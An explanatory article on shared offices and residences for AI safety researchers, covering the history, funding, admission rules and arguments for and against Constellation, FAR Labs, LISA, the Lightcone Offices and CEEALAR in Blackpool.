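# Shared offices and coworking hubs for AI safety researchers

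## What the hubs are and how they came about

An AI safety hub is a shared office or residence that an organisation runs mainly for people working on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Its members come from several organisations, or from none. Three of the best-known hubs opened in Berkeley, California: the Lightcone Offices, which closed in 2023, and Constellation and FAR Labs, which are still running. London has the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA). Blackpool, a seaside resort in northern England, has the Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research (CEEALAR), where people both live and work. Much of the case for hubs starts from the fact that, unusually for a research field, many AI safety researchers have no employer.

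### Researchers without an employer

In most sciences, people who want to do research look for a post at a university or company, which comes with a desk, a supervisor and colleagues. AI safety has too few such posts. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, who set up LISA, wrote that many strong researchers still struggle to find a role after a relevant PhD or a good training programme.

Training programmes are fixed-length courses and fellowships for new researchers. Two of them, MATS and ARENA, come up often in the history of the hubs because they are so often held in one. MATS pairs newcomers with established researchers, who mentor them through a project over a few months. Fox describes ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, as a four-to-five-week machine learning bootcamp with a focus on AI safety. ("Alignment" is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers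 intend.) Neither programme comes with a guaranteed job.

Some people would work as independent researchers anyway, living on a grant or savings with no employer and no formal supervisor. AI safety has no settled framework, and Fox and colleagues suspect that the most useful research agendas may not exist yet, so somebody with an unusual idea may find no employer who wants it. But funders will pay individuals. *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* is an account by a 29-year-old researcher who expected to make about $90,000 that year, spent about a day on each grant application and usually had an answer in about a month. The researcher was plainly happy with this life, but warned that it means "self-employment, and everything that goes with it".

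Such a person most obviously lacks criticism at home. *I'm leaving AI alignment* is an account by someone who became a research student at Kagoshima University in Japan in 2016, spent much of the year trying to get a job or an internship at an alignment organisation, and then took part-time work to pay the bills. By March 2020 they had decided to leave the field. The post explains that software either works or it doesn't, whereas research always left them doubting whether it was any use. More feedback would have helped, but they would have had to buy time and build relationships to get it.

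A commenter on *So you want to contribute to AI governance research* had a related problem. After doing the preparatory work for a project, the commenter found that another paper already covered the ground, and dropped the project because too little would have been new. The commenter added that it is hard to tell whether one has the right question or methods without a mentor or an institution. A person working at home has nobody to ask, but a colleague in a shared office might have known about the other paper.

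Fox and colleagues add some more practical wants:

- Introductions. Without a large network it is hard to find a co-founder, a first employee or a collaborator.
- Administration. A new project may have to set up a legal entity before it can receive a grant. An existing non-profit can spare it the trouble through fiscal sponsorship, which means taking in the money on the project's behalf.
- A suitable desk. An ordinary rented office has nobody who can help install PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, or spend ten minutes attacking a new idea. Some research conversations are also too sensitive to hold among strangers.

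The LISA team claim that lone researchers get less done, but they didn't measure this, and they were recruiting and raising money when they wrote it. The two individual accounts are more persuasive in one respect, because neither writer had an office to promote, though two accounts are too few to show how common the problem is.

### Offices, residences and venues

The Lightcone Offices illustrate how a hub differs from ordinary coworking. Their operator (the organisation that runs a hub and decides who may use it) rented rooms from WeWork, the commercial office company. When the operator decided to close the offices, Ben Pace, one of its staff, offered to put members in touch with WeWork so that they could rent the same rooms themselves. His message is reprinted in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023). Members could therefore have kept their rooms, but they would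 have lost an operator that chose who worked alongside them, provided food and paid the rent.

Shared offices like this are the commonest form of hub. A member has continuing access and goes home at night. The fittings vary little from one to the next: FAR.AI, the research non-profit behind FAR Labs, lists in *Programs* adjustable desks, large monitors, call booths, a 50-person event space, daily lunch and dinner, and regular seminars. LISA adds help with immigration and accommodation. Not every member is an independent researcher. LISA houses small organisations as well, and people who work remotely for universities and companies elsewhere. (It calls its long-term desk holders "residents", which is confusing, as they don't live there. They are members.)

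At a residence, people sleep where they work. One residence, CEEALAR, houses about 20 people at a time. CEEALAR, Ujvari and EP (2025) say in *CEEALAR (EA Hotel) Needs a New Roof* that they know of no other year-round place of its kind in their community.

A venue mainly hosts programmes and events, so its users stay for only a weekend or a few months. The example in Berkeley is Lighthaven, which the Lightcone team opened after giving up its offices. Pace wrote in early 2023 that he would prefer "an ongoing festival" of workshops and retreats, perhaps with a small office attached, to a building full of people he had committed to supporting long term. He later commented on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* that this description was pretty close to what had changed.

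In practice, these forms increasingly overlap. LISA houses MATS, ARENA and several other programmes alongside its ordinary members. Constellation now offers fellowships, an incubator for new organisations and a three-month programme for generalists, and CEEALAR planned a three-month AI safety fellowship for 2026. This overlap makes the hubs harder to judge. If a MATS fellow at LISA writes a good paper, the mentor, the funding and the office space may all have helped, and their contributions are hard to separate.

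### From the EA Hotel to LISA

Most of the people who built the hubs came from two overlapping communities, effective altruism (EA) and the rationalists. EA is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Idealist's *Centre for Effective Altruism* listing describes a global community thinking carefully about "the world's most pressing problems" and acting on them. Many members count the risk from advanced AI among those problems. The rationalists are people interested in reasoning well who gathered around LessWrong, a discussion site where AI risk has long been a main topic.

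In Berkeley the two are hard to tell apart. ES and Vaidehi, who wrote a newcomers' guide to the local EA community in 2022, found much more overlap there than anywhere else and attributed it to the city's focus on technical alignment work. They also described the community as overwhelmingly longtermist, meaning that its members give great weight to the long-run future of humanity. The early offices reflected this by admitting longtermists of several kinds, of whom AI safety researchers were the largest group.

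The oldest hub, the EA Hotel in Blackpool, England, dates from 2018 and gave people working on EA projects, including AI safety, a cheap place to live. It later renamed itself CEEALAR, as it announced in *The EA Hotel is now the Centre for Enabling EA Learning*, and became a registered charity. It was still taking bookings in 2026, and *AISafety.com Hackathon 2026* lists it as the venue for a four-day event that September.

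Lightcone Infrastructure ran the Lightcone Offices, which opened in August 2021 and closed on 24 March 2023. According to the EA Forum, it also built the current version of LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion. Habryka and Pace estimate that 500 to 600 people used the offices in all, counting guests and party-goers. In mid-2022, ES and Vaidehi put the regular population at about 40 people in a given week, with about 140 holding access.

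Constellation was open by 29 November 2021, when Jack R and billzito (2021) wrote in *Redwood Research is hiring for several roles* that Redwood "hosts and operates" it. Redwood Research is a Berkeley non-profit that does applied alignment research. They wrote that it had created the office so that longtermist organisations would share knowledge and collaborate, and that it was already looking for a sous chef. ES and Vaidehi wrote that summer that Lightcone had room for independent researchers and small projects, while Constellation was aimed more at organisations and was harder to get into.

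The two Redwood ventures then separated gradually. In June 2023 Open Philanthropy still called Constellation "a project of Redwood Research" and was paying for office space used by people from roughly 20 organisations. For a later grant, Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — General Support* described Constellation as an independent research centre. According to Redwood Research, Nate Thomas, who co-founded Redwood and led it for two years, became Constellation's chief executive while chairing Redwood's board. He is no longer chief executive. Nicole Ross holds the post on an interim basis, and the organisation is now called Constellation Institute.

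FAR Labs opened in downtown Berkeley in March 2023, the same month the Lightcone Offices closed. The two events seem connected, because FAR AI had been one of three organisations with their main office at Lightcone. About half a year later, FAR AI's *Announcing FAR Labs* reported roughly 30 members, most of them from four organisations. *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023) reported about 40 by December.

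LISA followed in September 2023. Its early members included Apollo Research and Leap Labs, two small research organisations, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses. LISA registered as a charity in January 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD* entry.

Newer hubs have opened since. In *Fundraising for Mox*, Austin recalls asking the leaders of Constellation, Lighthaven and FAR Labs why every AI safety hub was in Berkeley when so much of the important work on AI happens in San Francisco. Nobody had a good answer, and several said they hoped somebody else would fix it. He then opened Mox, a hub in San Francisco.

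Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, has paid for much of this. It has allocated more than $4 billion since 2014 to causes that include global health, biosecurity and AI safety, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025). Constellation received two grants, of $3 million and $3.2 million. Good Ventures, the foundation that works alongside Coefficient Giving, records $1.7 million over three years for FAR Labs, and Open Philanthropy lists a 2025 grant for LISA's general support. Some of Coefficient Giving's staff worked from Constellation while the funder was paying for the office, as it disclosed when it announced the 2023 grant.

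### Three views and four disagreements

All of this is field-building, work to increase the number, skill or organisation of people in AI safety rather than to do the research itself. People who have run hubs hold three different views on whether it works.

The operators of Constellation, FAR Labs and LISA think that a shared professional centre speeds up research, because capable people and young organisations will do more in one well-run building than they would apart. CEEALAR's staff are more concerned with who gets a chance in the first place. They argue that funders favour applicants with a track record, so offering a cheap residence can reach talented people whom funders miss. After running an office for a year and a half, Habryka and Pace came to fear that free desks do harm, because they help a whole community grow largely indiscriminately, and some of what that community does may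 leave the world worse off.

These views could each be right about a different building. But they imply different answers to four questions, and on each of these there is at least some evidence:

- Who should get a desk, and should they pay for it? LISA mostly admits people with a record of good research, and CEEALAR looks for people who haven't had the chance to build one.
- Do chance meetings turn into mentoring and joint work? Operators tend to promise that they do. Pace thought that few new projects had come out of collaborations at Lightcone, except between people who already knew each other well.
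- What do residents gain for the money? The difficulty here is the counterfactual, that is, what would have happened to the same person or project without the hub. Somebody who does well after six months in Blackpool might have done just as well in a flat in Leeds.
- Does a hub make its members think alike? The people at the next desk are a researcher's best source of criticism, but they may also be friends, future employers or, at Constellation, staff of the field's largest funder.

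## The case for a shared professional centre: Constellation, FAR Labs and LISA

LISA's founders made the longest argument for a professional centre, soon after opening their own. Constellation and FAR.AI make parts of the same argument on their websites and in job advertisements, with different emphases. All three were describing their own buildings to people they hoped to attract.

### LISA's argument, step by step

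Fox and colleagues wanted many people trying different things because the field had no settled framework. They accepted that companies, universities and governments were doing some of this work, but thought almost every line of research was short of money and attention. Universities have traditionally done most fundamental research for the public good, but Fox and colleagues doubted they could keep up alone because AI was moving so quickly. They wanted new kinds of institution alongside universities, and their examples were the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), Constellation, FAR Labs and LISA itself.

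They then picture the way into the field as a series of phases, from a talented and motivated person to a researcher who does high-impact work, and ask where people get stuck. LISA aims at the gap between the third and fourth phases, roughly between finishing a good training programme or PhD and having somewhere to do research. They chose this gap because individuals can do little about it themselves. Even a determined newcomer who can learn machine learning from a textbook can't create a job opening.

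Fox and colleagues claim that lone researchers get less done, but they conclude that support should go mostly to people who already have a mentor or collaborators, or whose record and temperament suggest that they would work well with new ones. The hub then gives them the wider circle they still lack, people who will keep up their motivation and argue with their ideas. This rule makes sense if the office exists to get good research done, but it leaves out many of the people who suffer most from working alone. A hub that followed it would probably have turned away the research student in Kagoshima who later left the field.

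LISA also wants to help people start new organisations, because there are too few employers. Founders lack introductions, legal help and suitable desks, and Fox and colleagues add that founders also lack a reputation. An unknown organisation will struggle to attract a well-known speaker or fill a workshop, but several in one building have a better chance.

LISA was meant to provide office space and conversation, take on some of its members' overheads and administration, and bring in training programmes so that new people and ideas kept arriving. Its founders hoped that within two years members would have produced significant research, some of it on agendas nobody had yet thought of, and that the small organisations based there would be more productive and better known. They also hoped that former members would hold important posts in industry, universities and government, including some people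 who would have had careers outside AI safety without LISA.

The claim that trained people stall is the easiest part of this case to check. LASR Labs, a research programme that works from LISA's office, told applicants for its summer 2026 cohort that 90% of its earlier alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security, at employers including the AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and OpenAI. If that is accurate, the typical LASR graduate does not stall, though LASR published the figure to attract applicants. Jobs may have become easier to find since LISA's founders wrote, or the shortage may never have much affected people good enough to get into LASR. Working in LISA's office may also have helped alumni get hired, which would support the founders' argument. The figure alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

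Fox, Brozowski and colleagues also posted their argument on the EA Forum, where one reader raised a different complaint. The reader wrote that plans of this kind show a possible route to a goal without specifying who will do what by when. This one had so many stages that AI might advance faster than the plan could be carried out, and its last stages depended on a single channel with no fallback. The two-year horizon partly addresses the concern about timing. But LISA's founders didn't say how many papers, new organisations or changed careers would count as success, so now that the two years are up, it is hard to say whether LISA did what it set out to do.

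The case for putting the centre in London is more concrete. Fox and colleagues wrote that it was the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices. It also had researchers and engineers who were keen to work on safety but could not or would not move to California because of visas, partners, family or culture. Britain's immigration rules were also easier for the training programmes than America's. The government had shown an interest by hosting the first AI safety summit and setting up its institute, and its policy-makers worked within half an hour of the researchers. LISA may therefore make more difference to somebody who can't get an American visa than another office in Berkeley would make to somebody already living there.

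### What LISA thought could go wrong

Fox and colleagues listed three risks. The most obvious was that the people and organisations they supported would do disappointing work. Their main answer was to house a wide range of research agendas at LISA, because it is hard to know in advance which are promising. LISA's founders said they expected some agendas to fail if the range was wide enough. They also planned to choose members mostly from people with a record of good research, and to review regularly whether each member's work still belonged at LISA. Holders of a planned LISA research fellowship would meet the research director every two weeks for criticism and advice, and report progress every three months.

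As another safeguard against disappointing work, LISA would track which areas of AI safety people regarded as more or less impactful and adjust its support to match. This partly conflicts with spreading its bets, because informed people in a small field tend to read the same papers and talk to each other. The more closely LISA follows their opinion, the more alike its bets become. Fox and colleagues gave no rule for deciding when to follow the consensus.

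Another worry was that the best researchers would not come or stay. LISA set up an advisory board of people from its member organisations, met with them often and planned a move to a larger office. Its founders were also reassured by the calibre of the people who had come by word of mouth alone. But they themselves raised the objection that, if a handful of researchers do most of the valuable work, AI companies might hire them all and leave LISA with the rest.

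They replied that a member who leaves for a safety job at a company is a success for LISA. Such people usually also have well-paid offers outside AI safety, and a productive, attractive office may keep them in the field. Many research agendas also have no industry backer, so someone else has to provide office space for the people pursuing them. I find this argument reasonable but incomplete.

But it lets LISA count members as successes whether they stay and publish or leave for Anthropic, and researchers that good might have done either without a place at LISA.

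The remaining worry was that the government's AI Safety Institute and other initiatives would make LISA redundant. Fox and colleagues called this a misconception. The institute concentrated on evaluating the most advanced models, whereas LISA was for fundamental research, and one of LISA's members, Apollo Research, was already the institute's partner. Their only point about other hubs and initiatives was that more of them would be good for the field and give researchers a choice.

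All three risks concern achieving too little. Fox and colleagues promised to guard against groupthink, but only as part of reducing the risk that members would fail. They did not consider that a successful hub might help people do harm. Habryka and Pace had closed the Lightcone Offices six months before LISA opened, partly because they feared this.

### How Constellation and FAR.AI make the case

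Constellation puts more emphasis on being in Berkeley, where most of the field already is. It tells founders that working in this cluster can change who sees their work, who challenges it and who joins them. This is compatible with LISA's case for London. If researchers benefit from being near each other, most of those who can move should probably go to the largest cluster, and those who can't will need a smaller one closer to home.

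In its job advertisement *Site Operations Lead*, which had closed by October 2025, Constellation also argues that a permanent office gives conversations and relationships time to develop, so that people come to trust each other and share what they know, whereas a conference ends after a few days. Pace drew nearly the opposite lesson from Lightcone, where he came to prefer a series of workshops and retreats. Constellation and Pace may have different kinds of collaboration in mind. Two strangers can discover a common interest at a weekend retreat, but they may need months of lunches together before either will share a half-finished idea.

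FAR.AI makes a narrower claim for its office. It does most of its research in-house, choosing projects that are too large for one academic or independent researcher and of little interest to a company. *What's New at FAR.AI* explains that the organisation would like to develop more such agendas, but its researchers and engineers don't have the time. Running an office is a way to help other people develop theirs. FAR.AI intends FAR Labs to make existing researchers more productive, and its workshops for machine learning researchers to bring in new ones. LISA and Constellation each try to do both in one building, which makes it harder to tell which part is working.

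### Who uses the buildings

Four groups supplied most of FAR Labs' early members, and FAR.AI calls them its anchor organisations. In December 2023 it named itself, MATS, and AI Impacts, which studies how AI is likely to develop, among the groups it was hosting. Several independent researchers worked alongside them. This arrangement helps people who work alone, because they join an office already full of colleagues. It also lets a few organisations shape the office's culture, and the office could empty quickly if one of them left.

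LISA depends more on visiting programmes. When it advertised for a chief executive in early 2025, it was housing ARENA, LASR Labs, the Pivotal fellowship and the follow-on phase of MATS. It also housed PIBBSS, which recruits researchers from other sciences, and Catalyze, which helps founders start AI safety organisations. The individual researchers at LISA had ties to more than 50 other organisations and universities.

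This mixture follows from LISA's diagnosis that people stall after training programmes. Holding a programme in a building where possible employers and co-founders already work should help, because participants will at least have met some of them by the time they finish.

Some people need a shared office only part of the time. LISA offers an affiliate membership for people who only want to come to talks and workshops. In reply to comments on their post, Fox and colleagues said they expected many applications from short-term visitors from America or Europe, and from people in Britain who would come in once or twice a week. One commenter, who worked on policy, cared most about the meeting rooms. They described travelling to London and then crossing the city to four or five places in a day for meetings that could all have been held in one building.

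Constellation is the largest and most varied of the three. It houses more than 25 organisations working on subjects such as government policy, tests of what AI systems can do, and control (ways to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm). Fellows, funders, government officials and staff of the leading AI companies also spend time there. Its Senior Briefings programme, run by a former civil rights litigator, brings in senior decision-makers from outside the field to learn about the risks.

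### Talks, meals and paperwork

Much of the conversation at these centres happens at events the operators arrange. Constellation and FAR Labs each hold a weekly seminar, and FAR Labs adds lightning talks, happy hours and lunchtime learning sessions. LISA has hosted Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. In spring 2026 it listed an interview with the philosopher Will MacAskill, a talk on automating control research, and hackathons run with BlueDot Impact. Constellation also occasionally holds larger events, such as a workshop in August 2024 where participants discussed memos on AI policy, and a day of technical talks for people from industry in November 2025.

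Meals serve the same purpose. Constellation employs an executive chef with more than 20 years in Bay Area restaurants, and expects the food to make the office a gathering place. LISA's founders promised long-term members lunch and dinner, as at FAR Labs, and LISA offers visiting programmes a weekly breakfast club. Free dinners keep people in the building when they have stopped working and feel like talking, though the talk may not lead to anything.

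Operational help is less visible but may be worth more to a new organisation. LISA planned to offer fiscal sponsorship. Suppose two researchers finish a training programme and have been promised a large grant, but have no organisation to receive it. They would have to register a company or charity themselves, open a bank account, set up a payroll and learn to keep accounts that satisfy the funder. A fiscal sponsor holds the money for them, pays the bills and reports to the funder, so the researchers can start work. In exchange they give up some independence, because the sponsor is legally responsible for how they spend the money. Once the project is large enough, they can set up their own organisation and leave.

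LISA also planned to act as an employer of record, formally employing a project's staff and handling their contracts and tax while someone else directed their work. Both services were still "upcoming" when Fox and colleagues wrote. Constellation began in a similar way, inside Redwood Research.

### Constellation's programmes

Constellation has gone furthest beyond renting out desks. It now describes four strategies. "Mobilization" means finding capable people and placing them in important jobs across the field. "Incubation" is support for founders, and "growth" is help for organisations that already exist. "Convening" covers the events and the shared office. Someone who wants to work there can come in by several routes, as Constellation describes them:

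| Route | Who it is for | Length | What it involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra Fellowship | Newer researchers | 3–6 months | A funded project with a senior adviser, on technical safety, governance, strategy or field-building |
| Visiting Fellowship | People already working on AI safety full-time | 3–6 months | Fellows continue their own work from the Berkeley office |
| Generator Residency | Generalists | 3 months | An in-person programme, new in summer 2026 |
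| Incubator | Founders of new organisations | Not stated | Office space, operational support and introductions |
| General hosting | Selected people and teams | Short visits or continuing access | Use of the office |

Constellation's staff also support two fellowships that carry the names of AI companies, the Anthropic Fellows Program and the OpenAI Fellowship.

Astra, like MATS, gives a newcomer a project, an adviser, money and a desk at once, so it is hard to tell from a good result how much the desk helped. The Visiting Fellowship comes closer to isolating the effect of the place, because the fellows' surroundings change while their main work stays the same. According to Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship*, the fellows come from universities, companies, governments and other non-profits, and continue their work while they look for collaborators. Constellation pays for travel, housing,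 meals and office space, and takes a new group every quarter. If it compared the fellows' work and collaborators before and after a visit with those of similar applicants it had turned down, it would have a fair test of its central claim.

Constellation reports that dozens of people from its programmes have taken safety jobs at organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the American and British government institutes, METR (a non-profit that tests AI models) and Redwood Research, which created Constellation. This shows that employers want these people, but Constellation chose them partly because they were promising, so some might have found similar jobs anyway.

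### Growth since 2023

Constellation has grown quickly. An advertisement that had closed by October 2025 gave attendance as over 100 people a week, on five floors of a building in downtown Berkeley. By mid-June 2026, Constellation's *Program Coordinator (UX)* gave the figure as over 200. Constellation now says it has seven floors.

However, the number of people may not have doubled in those eight months. Constellation used the same description in both advertisements and changed only the number, so the earlier figure may have been out of date. Both figures count people who came in during a week, which is a looser measure than membership. Hundreds more researchers come for shorter visits each year.

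FAR Labs has stayed small. It had about 40 members by the end of 2023 and was aiming for 40 to 50. Almost two years later it still had just over 40, according to FAR.AI's *Co-working Space Manager* (2025). Over the same period, FAR.AI's own staff grew from 12 to more than 30. If many of them work in Berkeley, the space left for other organisations may have shrunk.

FAR Labs appears to be still open. In July 2026 FAR.AI's home page was titled *FAR.AI is a research & education non-profit* and listed the office among its programmes. A month later the title was *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, with more emphasis on testing models for their developers and advising governments. The new description suggests that FAR.AI no longer sees running an office as central to its work. But in late November FAR.AI was still inviting applications on its *Programs* page and offering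 visitors up to four weeks free, which is good evidence that the office is open, although the page could be out of date.

LISA moved to Holywell Row, near Old Street, and has become more formal as it has grown. Until 2025 it had no chief executive. When it advertised the post, LISA said its leadership consisted of Mike Brozowski, the operations director, and James Fox, the research director. By then it described the office as its primary project, which was more modest and probably more accurate than the founders' talk of building a movement.

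The six trustees listed in the Charity Commission entry include Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, and Ryan Kidd, a member of LISA's founding team. Henry Sleight, who sat on LISA's first advisory board, now works at Constellation. People move between these centres and help to run each other's. This must make it easier to share what works, but it also makes the operators' shared belief in professional hubs weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be.

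## The case for a cheap residence: CEEALAR in Blackpool

LISA's founders wanted people who had already done good research and had nowhere to continue it. Five years earlier, in *EA Hotel with free accommodation and board for two years*, Greg Colbourn (2018) had offered a home to people who might do something useful if they didn't have to worry about rent. He had lost time to menial jobs, and he thought this was especially wasteful for talented effective altruists because so many causes were short of good work.

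### Two years of free board

Blackpool's economy has declined, and its hotels are very cheap. Colbourn paid £130,000 for one with 17 bedrooms, a dining room, a lounge and a bar. He planned to cover the first year's running costs himself, largely from cryptocurrency gains, and hoped other donors would join him later.

Residents would get a free room, vegan meals, cleaning and laundry, plus £30 a week, for up to two years. They could teach themselves economics or programming, write up research, or start a charity or a software company. In return they would have to promise to work towards doing as much good as they could, but Colbourn set no targets. He expected each resident to cost about £5,700 a year. A stay would be worthwhile if it did more good than giving that sum to a highly effective charity, after allowing for what the resident would have done otherwise. Many residents could fail this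 test as long as one succeeded spectacularly. His inspiration was the Chelsea Hotel in New York, where artists produced famous work and many guests paid no rent.

Colbourn also considered giving out grants. But he estimated that even a frugal person in London needed about £15,000 a year, so the same money would fund about a third as much of their time as it would in a hotel. A hotel would also save each resident an hour or two of housework a day. By the same reasoning about costs, he thought he should fund people willing to live just as cheaply in South-East Asia.

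He knew that some residents would waste their time. He had procrastinated through most of his own PhD, but during it he discovered LessWrong and the 3D printing that later became his business. He was therefore reluctant to supervise anyone closely. He suggested a one-page progress report every three months, and perhaps a probation period.

### From every cause to catastrophic risks

In an early fundraising post, the EA Hotel described 15 residents, of whom seven were doing independent research, five were starting charities, two were studying and one was handling operations for an EA organisation. When the hotel became a charity in 2020, as CEEALAR, it stopped subsidising people who were "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate).

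The share of residents working on AI safety gradually grew. By about 2023 it was between a third and half at any one time, according to a staff member answering questions on Manifund, a site where CEEALAR sought funding. Late that year CEEALAR formally narrowed its aim to global catastrophic risks, such as advanced AI and engineered pandemics. More than 95% of recent applicants were already working on these risks. A recent resident who worked on global health was disappointed, and was told that the change mainly reflected who was applying and who might fund CEEALAR.

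In 2024, CEEALAR's *Applications open* invited people who already worked on catastrophic risks, or who had achieved something in another field and wanted to move into this one. In January 2025, however, CEEALAR still asked only that applicants be committed to improving the world, able to work independently and keen to develop. It now reserves subsidised places for people working to reduce existential risk. But when a commenter complained in late 2025 that it was relying too heavily on fears of AI doom within a few years, its staff replied that it remained "roughly cause-neutral".

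### The argument from legibility

CEEALAR's case depends on legibility. An applicant is legible if a stranger can see their ability on paper, for example from a good degree or a list of publications. CEEALAR and colleagues accept that funders are sensible to look for this, but it leads funders to miss founders with very early-stage projects, people changing careers without EA credentials, and researchers whose ideas don't fit an existing category. Many of these people never apply because they expect to be turned down. So a funder may never learn how many good people it is missing, although it can see every grant that fails.

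If a funder lowered its standards, most of the extra people would probably achieve little, and a year's salary is a lot to spend on finding out who would do more. CEEALAR risks less by giving somebody a room for a few weeks. During that time its staff see how they think, work with others and respond to setbacks, which are hard to judge from an application. If the stay goes well it can continue, and if not, CEEALAR has lost very little.

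Suppose CEEALAR had ten rooms for a year. It could give each room to one person for the whole year, or give each newcomer six weeks and let three in ten stay on for the rest of the year. Under the second plan, the average newcomer would use about 20 weeks of room rather than 52, so the ten rooms could take about 26 people. If exceptional people are rare and hard to recognise in advance, trying 26 is much better than trying ten.

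Sasha Cooper, a former trustee, pointed out on Manifund that a funder usually pays a lump sum, whereas people at a residence can also follow the work and help when there are problems. The research student in Kagoshima might have been a good candidate for such a residence.

I think this is a strong argument for short trials, but it depends on two things that CEEALAR can't take for granted.

One assumption is that there are enough promising people to fill the rooms. The trustees' annual report for 2023–24, in *Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research*, gives average occupancy by subsidised residents as 56%, against a target of 80%. The trustees attributed the low occupancy partly to a shortage of money for part of the year. But a hotel with empty rooms gains less from moving residents on quickly.

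The other is that the staff can recognise good work. Staff who share a kitchen with somebody can learn whether they work hard and take criticism well, but are much less likely to learn whether their theory of how neural networks represent goals is correct. CEEALAR says that Attila Ujvari, who now runs it, previously led healthcare and personnel teams for the US Army and worked in operations, product management and start-up mentoring. Besides Colbourn, CEEALAR's *Our Team* page lists two trustees, a professor of finance and economics and an assistant professor of accounting. Outside advisers help to review extensions, and for technical research their opinion probably matters more than anything the staff observe day to day.

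### Getting in and staying on

An application takes half an hour to an hour. CEEALAR usually decides within two weeks, but it may wait until eight weeks before the proposed arrival to put together a group who will work well alongside each other. Applicants don't need credentials, but they have to know what they want to work on and why it would reduce existential risk, be able to work without much direction, and explain what CEEALAR would let them do that they couldn't do elsewhere.

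Successful applicants become "grantees". They get a private or shared room for up to six weeks and pay between £0 and £900 a month for room and food, depending on what they can afford. A few also receive a stipend. Residents now take turns cooking dinner. Anyone sympathetic who can pay their own way can stay as a "patron" for £30 a night or more, which helps subsidise everyone else. A month at the minimum patron rate costs about £900, roughly the same as the most a grantee pays.

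Grantees can then apply for extensions of up to three months at a time, to a total of twelve months. CEEALAR has made these much harder to get, as a comparison between its older *Extension policy* and the current rules in CEEALAR's *Extend your stay* shows:

| Extension | Older policy | Current policy |
|---|---|---|
| First | The resident fits in and isn't disruptive | Clear evidence of output, and a dated plan with measurable milestones |
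| Second | The resident has been productive, preferably more so than they would have been elsewhere | Milestones met, and output well above what the resident would have managed elsewhere |
| Third | The resident is planning or starting on what comes next | Applications or a launch under way, with signs of outside interest such as interviews |

Under both policies the year is a soft limit, and managers, trustees and advisers can agree to exceptions.

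The new rules make it harder to drift, but they conflict somewhat with the argument from legibility. CEEALAR tells applicants that it cares about their work's impact and not their karma, the score that EA Forum users receive from other readers' votes. Six weeks later it asks for links to public work, along with numbers such as page views and karma. A third extension also requires some sign that employers, funders or collaborators are interested. Someone whose strange idea needs six months to produce anything could be admitted and then struggle to stay.

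CEEALAR makes some allowances for such people. Residents whose work isn't public can offer a mentor's testimonial or a private demonstration, and those who fell short of their plans can explain what they learned. It also seems reasonable to expect more from residents after several months of support than when they arrive. But a lot depends on how staff use their discretion, and the written rules favour people whose work produces visible results quickly.

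### Why funders said no in 2019

The hotel ran short of money within about 17 months of Colbourn's announcement. In October 2019, *EA Hotel Fundraiser 5* (CEEALAR, 2019) appealed for help with running costs of about £5,700 a month. Colbourn expected to tell residents that from 1 December they would have to pay rent or leave. He feared that each departure would raise the cost per person and drive out someone else. Within two weeks, donors had given about £9,500 and residents had paid about £4,000 they owed, enough to last until February.

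Several people tried to explain why larger donors had held back. One forum user, sideawayfromthewind, listed practical reasons. The hotel wasn't yet a charity, so donors couldn't claim tax relief, and it was too new to have a history of successful fundraising. It also hadn't finished an account of what its guests had achieved, and several donors wanted to see concrete output rather than an estimate of the hotel's value.

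Others had more basic doubts. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes EA grants, had written some months earlier that the hotel was more likely to do net harm than most projects the manager had recommended, though the harm was unlikely to be great. One complaint was that the hotel had been too keen on publicity. The Economist's *Daytrippers and utilitarians* (2018) had described it to a general readership within months of its opening. Colbourn replied that he had never sought the coverage, and that the magazine had sent a journalist after being told not to.

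The clearest refusal came in November from Nicole Ross, who evaluated applications to EA Grants, a scheme run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. Funders seldom explain such decisions in public, but Colbourn had encouraged her to. Ross gave three reasons for not wanting to cover the hotel's general costs:

- Management, including the choice of guests and projects. Colbourn agreed that there was room for improvement, but thought things hadn't been too bad. He suspected a philosophical disagreement about whom to admit, though he didn't know which guests she had in mind.
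- The risk of trouble between people living together, and the handling of a staffing issue. Colbourn noted that universities house far more people communally. He could say little about the staffing issue in public, but believed he had dealt with it properly after taking advice.
- The handling of past publicity. Ross accepted that the situations had been difficult, but thought an excellent version of the hotel would have done better. Colbourn asked what it should have done, and pointed out that there had been no further incidents in the past year.

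Julia Wise, also of the Centre for Effective Altruism, disputed any suggestion that the Centre had given Colbourn no feedback. She had repeatedly raised the staffing problem, but did not think funders should issue ultimatums about whom a project employs. She later clarified that she didn't think anything had gone badly wrong. Like most projects, this one didn't get an EA Grant.

This exchange doesn't quite fit the idea that funders overlook whatever they can't read on paper. Ross and Wise knew the hotel fairly well, and their doubts were about how Colbourn ran it. Ross was still willing to help recruit a good community manager, and to consider contributing to the manager's salary if the hotel found its general funding elsewhere. But she named no guest or project she considered a mistake, so her criticism of the selection is impossible to check. Public criticism may also have been milder than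 private opinion. *$100 Prize to Best Argument Against Donating to the EA Hotel*, a 2019 post, allowed anonymous entries because it was socially risky to speak badly of the residents.

The hotel survived, and by August 2020 it had money for the next few months and was recruiting two managers, with advice from Ross and others. EA Grants was closing by then, so Ross's possible contribution to a salary never came.

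### Distance, selection and tired staff

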